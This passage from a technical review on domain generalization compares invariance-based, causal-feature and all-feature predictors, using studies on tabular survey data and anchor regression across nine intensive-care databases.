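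It may not matter to a user whether a good result on sketches comes from generalization or from earlier exposure to sketches, but it does if the next domain is one that the web hardly covers, such as images from a new type of medical scanner. Pretraining also doesn't always add robustness beyond what accuracy on the training distribution predicts. Miller and colleagues found that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was the same for models pretrained on ImageNet as for other models on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but different on the wildlife photographs.

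### Features that only some domains share

Some researchers argue that invariance methods do badly because they discard too much information. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) consider features whose distribution given the label must be the same in every training domain. They prove that, if the best features satisfy this requirement exactly, adding a domain cannot increase the information those features contain about the label. Features that are invariant across four domains are also invariant across any three of them, so adding a fourth domain can rule out candidate features but cannot add new ones.

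Suppose a finding appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other patients at hospitals A and B. At hospital C, an older scanner cannot show the finding, but image noise is mistaken for it in 10% of both groups. A method that requires invariance across all three hospitals has to discard the finding, even though it would be useful at a new hospital with a scanner like A's.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore train a network with several parts, called experts, and a router that weights each expert based on the image. An expert's features have to match only between the domains where the router uses it. In the example, one expert could use the finding for images like those from A and B, while another handles images like those from C. This requires that the kind of scanner be identifiable from the image. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than strong competing methods on DomainBed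 datasets.

Their theorem does not show that the discarded information would have been useful in a new domain. In Colored MNIST, requiring invariance across all three domains removes colour. Removing it lowers the information about the label but protects the predictor. In another experiment, accuracy rose and then fell as they added training domains under a fixed training budget. This fits their argument, but the fall could also be due to less training per domain.

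*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a representation must keep all the information about the causes of the label to predict well in every domain. With few training domains, a penalty can remove some of that information without visibly lowering training accuracy, because the remaining features are enough to fit the training data. Methods that average several networks, or several stages of one network's training, are less likely to lose this information. Vuong and colleagues note that such methods have beaten ERM by a large margin, unlike most methods based on invariance.

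Diaz and colleagues prove that if unstable features contain information that the stable ones lack, then in every domain the best predictor using both is more accurate than the best one using stable features alone. But the best way to combine them may differ between domains, as it does in the model with a cause and a symptom, and the proof does not show how to find it for a new domain without test data.

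MaskGen gives the network both the raw scan and features that hardly change between types of scanner. During training, it hides a random part of this input so the network cannot rely on the raw scan alone. The stable features come from a model trained only on synthetic images, which rules out overlap with the test scans. These features alone did no better than raw scans with extensive data augmentation.

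## Natural shifts in population and hospital data

Surveys and medical records allow a direct test of the causal argument, because researchers can often judge which columns of a table cause the label. They can train one predictor on the likely causes and another on every column, then compare the two in a new domain.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this comparison on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from the TableShift benchmark. In every task, the predictors that used all the columns did best, both in the training domains and in the new one.

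### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt relied on published research and on advice from a doctor in intensive care. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. A wider group, the "arguably causal" features, adds those that may also be affected by the label and those whose effect on it is plausible but uncertain. In the diabetes task, which has 25 features, the sorting looks like this:

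| Group | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4 features) | education, sex, marital status, former smoking | known to affect the risk of diabetes |
| Arguably causal (13 more) | obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking | affect the risk, but a diagnosis also leads people to change their habits |
| Anti-causal (6) | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | diabetes makes the illnesses more likely and gives people a reason to get insured |

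The other two features belong to none of these groups. Some of the choices are debatable. For example, a smoker may quit because of a diabetes diagnosis, which would make former smoking partly an effect of diabetes.

The worst-case theorem applies to the complete set of direct causes, and neither the narrow nor the wide group matches that set exactly. The narrow group leaves out obesity. Suppose that among people with a given level of education, diabetes affects 20% of those who are obese and 5% of the others, in every domain. If 30% of these people are obese in the training domain and 50% in the test domain, the share with diabetes rises from 9.5% to 12.5%. A predictor that uses education but not obesity is then unstable, even though education is a true cause. The wide group includes obesity but may also include effects of the disease, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain.

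### All features against the causes

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had several training domains, and tried 50 settings for each. They chose the settings by training-domain validation. The table shows approximate accuracies for four of the tasks, from the weakest predictors to the strongest.

| Task | Domains differ in | Causal / arguably causal / all features | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
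|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | race | 4 / 17 / 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| High or low income | region (test: New England) | 4 / 15 / 23 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Unemployment | education (test: no high-school diploma) | 11 / 21 / 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Death in hospital | insurance (test: Medicare) | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

The full set of features performed best in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, and the arguably causal features did better than the causal ones. In the test domain, the predictors differ by at most about one percentage point for diabetes, but by up to 20 points for income.

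Nastl and Hardt found no sign that causal predictors lose less accuracy when the domain changes, which could happen even if they were less accurate overall. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal predictor had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal features were so uninformative that the models predicted the more common outcome in almost every case.

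In five tasks, some features were plausibly effects of the label. On their own, these features predicted no better than always guessing the majority label in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the test domain in all five tasks. This is possible because an effect of the label that is unstable by itself can be stable in combination with the causes.

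Methods that search for invariance did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM, REx and three similar methods, and none of these methods improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although the number of weeks worked is clearly a result of unemployment.

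Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain their findings. They removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. They found subsets that clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student at a new school solves a problem in an online learning program. All the successful random subsets lacked the column for the skill the problem tests. The one column worth dropping was therefore a causal feature, since that skill obviously affects whether a student succeeds.

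### Whether the assumptions hold

Nastl and Hardt state that their findings do not contradict the theory, and conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. The hospital task shows one way the assumptions can fail. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and age is one of the five causal features. A model trained on patients with other insurance therefore has to extrapolate to patients older than most of those it was trained on, and invariance does not help with extrapolation.

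The causal effect itself may also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of class size, which affected teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. They note that social scientists generally do not expect causal relationships to be universal.

They also suggest why using all the features might be right. They argue that if every domain is a reweighted version of every other, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when one state has more old people than another. If the weights also depend on the label, for example because a disease is more common in one domain, the best classifier can change.

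In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three tasks in which the causal predictors were furthest behind those that use all the features: income, public health insurance and voting. They used plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the label changes between the domains. This relation changed the most for many features in the causal groups, including race and place of birth in the income task and age in the insurance task. It changed little or not at all for many features outside these groups. A predictor that uses all the features can rely on these stable ones, so Machlanski and colleagues find its success unsurprising.

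They conclude that either the sorting was wrong or there were unrecorded confounders. The obesity example suggests a third possibility, that a different cause became more common. In that example, this changes education's relation to diabetes even though education is a real cause and nothing is confounded. Values calculated for one feature at a time cannot show whether the label's relation to all its causes together is stable.

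Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before selecting them. Such a check requires several large training domains, which about half of the tasks lack. Using the test domain for this check would break the rules of domain generalization.

Their simulation shows when causal features do win. It generates the label as

$$Y=aX+s\,b^\top R+\text{noise of variance }1,$$

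where $X$ is the causal feature, $R$ contains the features they call non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. They compared a linear regression on $X$ with one on all the features. If $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, the regression on all the features did better. If $s$ changed to −1, the regression on $X$ did better.

The causal feature is the better choice only if the change is large enough, as with the noisy symptom in the earlier model. If $X$ and $R$ are uncorrelated with mean zero and training data are unlimited, leaving $R$ out helps only when $s$ is below 1/2.

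But in the equation as written, $R$ helps determine $Y$, so its features would count as direct causes whose effects change. The simulation compares stable features with unstable ones, and it would give the same errors if the labels "causal" and "non-causal" were swapped.

Reversals occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt describe an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of death to be treated at home. In the hospital data, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A predictor that treats asthma as a sign of low risk could endanger patients who stay at home.

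### Hidden confounders as an explanation

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounders explain why ordinary training rivals specialized methods and why adding non-causal features improves accuracy in new domains. In a task about food stamps, for example, a state's economic policy, which the data do not record, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the confounder's distribution differs between states, the relation between the recorded features and the label generally differs too.

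Their analysis uses mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the average amount that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$, measured here in bits, and $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the amount it reveals when $C$ is already known. Let $E$ be the domain, $\varphi$ the features a model computes, and $\hat Y$ its prediction. Then

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\varphi;Y\mid E)-\tfrac12 I(\varphi;E\mid Y)+\tfrac12 I(Y;E)+\tfrac12 I(\varphi;E)-\tfrac12 I(Y;E\mid\varphi)-I(\varphi;Y\mid\hat Y).$$

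The left-hand side is how much the prediction reveals about the label. The terms on the right are, in order:

- *Conditional informativeness*: how much the features reveal about the label within a domain.
- *Variation*: how much the features differ between domains among cases with the same label.
- *Label shift*: how much the label frequencies differ between domains.
- *Feature shift*: how much the distribution of the features differs between domains.
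- *Concept shift*: how much the domain still reveals about the label once the features are known.
- *Residual*: what the features reveal about the label beyond what the prediction already does.

The formula comes from expanding $I(\varphi;Y)$ as $I(\varphi;Y\mid E)+I(\varphi;E)-I(\varphi;E\mid Y)$, expanding it again with $\varphi$ and $Y$ exchanged, averaging the two expansions, and subtracting the residual.

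For example, suppose a symptom agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one domain and 10% in another, where the domains are equally large and both labels are equally common in each. Conditional informativeness, variation and concept shift are then all 0.53 bits, and the label and feature shifts are zero. The symptom is informative within each domain, but subtracting half the variation and half the concept shift leaves 0.53 − 0.265 − 0.265 = 0 bits of information about the label for a model that isn't told the domain.

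Reddy and colleagues then claim that the four shift terms cancel if a hidden confounder affects both the features and the label, and the features are all causes or all effects of the label. Only conditional informativeness minus the residual would remain, so a model should learn relations specific to each domain. The abstract of the published 2026 version, also titled *When Shift Happens*, repeats that good generalization requires such relations.

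The theorem does not hold in general. For features that cause the label, the proof assumes that variation is at least as large as feature shift and that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. But the two expressions for $I(\varphi;Y)$ imply that both inequalities can hold only if both are equalities.

In a counterexample to the theorem, two hospitals have equal numbers of patients. Every patient at one hospital has an unrecorded risk factor, and no patient at the other has it. A recorded exposure occurs in 90% of patients with the risk factor and 10% of those without it. The disease has a base probability of 10%, and the exposure adds 10 percentage points and the risk factor 70. In the pooled data, 83% of exposed patients and 17% of unexposed patients have the disease, so the exposure provides 0.34 bits of information about the disease. Within either hospital, it provides only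 0.006 bits. Under the theorem, these two amounts should be equal.

### Why non-causal features can replace a confounder

The idea that non-causal features can stand in for a hidden confounder does not depend on this theorem. Suppose

$$X\leftarrow U+N_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+U+N_Y,\qquad W_j\leftarrow U+N_j,$$

where $U$ is the hidden confounder and $W_1,\dots,W_k$ are recorded features that it also affects. All the noise terms are Gaussian, and they and $U$ have mean zero and variance 1 in training. The features $W_j$ have no effect on $Y$, but each one is a noisy measurement of $U$. If $U$ has mean $m$ in the test domain, the best linear predictor from training has an error of

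$$1+\frac{1}{k+2}+\frac{m^2}{(k+2)^2}.$$

Each added feature gives a better estimate of $U$, so both the ordinary error and the damage from the shift decrease.

| Predictor | Error without a shift | Error at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect only (outputs $X$) | 2 | 11 |
| Regression on $X$ | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Regression on $X$ and one stand-in | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Regression on $X$ and eight stand-ins | 1.1 | 1.19 |

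This fits what Nastl and Hardt found. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, adding stand-ins for the confounder also reduced the error, but this works only if their relation to the confounder stays the same. For example, a survey question that people in another state interpret differently could make the predictor worse.

Reddy and colleagues also gave a model the mean, quantiles and other summary statistics of $X$ in each domain. These contained enough information about the confounder to recover the correct relation between $X$ and $Y$. But computing them for a new domain requires a sample from that domain, which domain generalization does not allow. Another approach is a mixture of models, one for each value of the confounder. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) develops such a method. According to Reddy and colleagues, it requires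 every value of the confounder in the test domain to have occurred in training.

The evidence that hidden confounders explain the results on real data is weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated the four shifts in eight TableShift datasets, found all of them in every dataset, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But the same pattern can arise without hidden confounders, for example if states differ in both their populations and their rules for who can get food stamps. The estimates are also unreliable, because the estimated concept shift is between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight datasets, even though a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information.

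Their accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives averages over the eight datasets from the 2025 preprint, in percent. Group DRO trains a model to do well on the group where its error is largest.

| Method | Training domains: causal | Arguably causal | All | Test domain: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
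| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With boosted trees, using all the features instead of only the causal ones adds 7.1 points in the test domain, but the arguably causal features account for 6.8 of those. Three of the five methods did slightly worse with all the features than with the arguably causal ones. Much of the advantage therefore comes from features like obesity, which may well be causes. An incomplete list of causes could explain that part without any hidden confounder.

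The low scores of IRM and REx are weak evidence of what these methods can achieve, because they are averages over five random settings rather than tuned ones. Boosted trees still did best. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that boosting handles hidden confounding in tabular data better than methods designed for new domains.

### Nine intensive-care databases

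The largest study with a positive result comes from intensive care. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering 400,000 patients. Its models predicted circulatory failure, acute kidney injury, and future blood levels of lactate and creatinine (a high creatinine level is a sign of poor kidney function).

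Londschien and colleagues' models used all of the 100 to 200 features prepared for each task, without trying to sort them, and included a penalty for relations that vary between databases. They give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere, but their correlation with death depends on how ill patients are when doctors prescribe them, which can differ between hospitals.

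The penalty comes from anchor regression and grows when a model's predictions are systematically too high or too low for a whole database. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\gamma=1$ means no penalty. Londschien and colleagues also built anchor boosting, a version with boosted trees, but the robustness theorem for linear models does not cover it.

Models tested on one of the six core databases were trained on the other five. The remaining three databases differ more from the rest, so they were used only to test models trained on all six core databases. The table shows how much a penalty could reduce the squared error when predicting the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead.

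| Test database | Anchor boosting | Linear anchor regression |
|---|---|---|
| eICU (207 US hospitals) | about 1% | small |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | about 1% | none reported |
| MIMIC-III (Boston, 2001–2008) | about 1% | small |
| SICdb (Salzburg) | none reported | 1–3% |
| NWICU (12 hospitals around Chicago) | about 1% | none reported |
| Zigong (Chinese patients with suspected infections) | none reported | 1–3% |
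| PICdb (Chinese children's hospital) | about 3% | 1–3% |

For acute kidney injury, the gain on a measure suited to rare events was about 4% in the children's hospital and about 1% in some of the other databases.

### What a gain is worth in patients

A gain of 1% is much smaller than the variation in error between databases, so Londschien and colleagues translated the gains into numbers of patients. They trained models on increasingly large samples of only local patients and recorded how many patients a model needed to match the one trained elsewhere.

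By this measure, some of the small gains are large. With a good choice of $\gamma$, it took around twice as many local patients to match anchor boosting on MIMIC-III, or linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, as to match the same model without the penalty. A model already trained on many patients improves slowly with each new one, so even a small reduction in error can require many more patients. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported model with or without the penalty, so the 3% gain there corresponds to only a few patients.

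### Choosing the strength of the penalty

These gains depend on choosing a value of $\gamma$ that suits the test database, but a user has no test data to choose it with. Londschien and colleagues tried leave-one-domain-out validation, picking the $\gamma$ with the best average result. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which is reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones.

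This may be because creatinine levels are so different in the children's hospital. The average log-creatinine is −0.38 there and between 0.12 and 0.27 in the six core databases, so the children's hospital is about ten times as far from the core databases' overall average as a typical core database is. In the linear theory, $\gamma$ grows with the square of the shift, so a shift ten times as large would require a $\gamma$ of around 100. The comparison is rough because part of the difference in creatinine comes from features included in the model's input, such as age.

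Choosing $\gamma$ by the worst omitted database does not solve the problem, because some databases are harder to predict than others. The user also cannot rely on an estimate of how large the shift will be. In the linear models, making the ordinary penalty on large weights ten times stronger made the best $\gamma$ about ten times smaller, and Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this.

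The choice of anchor mattered less. The penalty still helped when the anchor was patients' diagnosis codes instead of the name of the database. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so using them violates the assumption that nothing else in the system influences the anchor.

### Three regimes as local data accumulate

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere will soon have patients of its own. Londschien and colleagues distinguish three regimes, depending on how many there are:

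1. With very few local patients, the hospital should use the external model as it is. This is domain generalization.
2. With more, it should refit the external model to its own patients. This is domain adaptation.
3. With enough, it should ignore the external data and train a model on its own patients alone.

For linear models, refitting means minimizing

$$\sum_{i\in\text{local}}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\alpha\,\|\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{ext}}\|^2,$$

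where $\hat\beta_{\text{ext}}$ contains the weights of the external model. A large $\alpha$ keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and cross-validation on the local patients determines its value. With boosted trees, the hospital keeps the questions each tree asks about a patient and updates only the values that the tree outputs. This requires fewer patients than learning new trees.

For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task. They stopped helping once data from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For predicting lactate or creatinine in the children's hospital, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. Even a hospital that differs this much from the others would therefore benefit more from collecting its own data than from searching for the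 ideal $\gamma$.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Nastl and Hardt found that the causes of the label are not enough for good prediction. Londschien and colleagues found that a model that uses all its features can often benefit from knowing how training domains differ. These results are compatible because dropping a feature discards all its information about the label, while anchor regression keeps the feature and reduces its weight only as far as this makes average errors more equal between databases.

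Many of Nastl and Hardt's domains are groups within one survey, such as people of different races or levels of education, who all answered the same questions. The intensive-care databases, by contrast, come from hospitals with different equipment and treatment policies, so there is more reason to expect some relations to change. They also provide five or six domains to learn from, whereas half of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had too few training domains for any method that looks for invariance. On the other tasks, Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and REx but not anchor regression.

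The two studies also judged success differently. Nastl and Hardt chose every setting without test data and counted correct yes-or-no predictions. A 1% reduction in squared error might not change any of those predictions. In intensive care, a penalty can achieve the full gains when $\gamma$ suits the test database, but the gains are smaller when the user has to choose $\gamma$ from the training databases. Londschien and colleagues compared their models with the same models without a penalty, not with models restricted to causes, so their results are not evidence that a hospital should discard the non-causal columns in its records.
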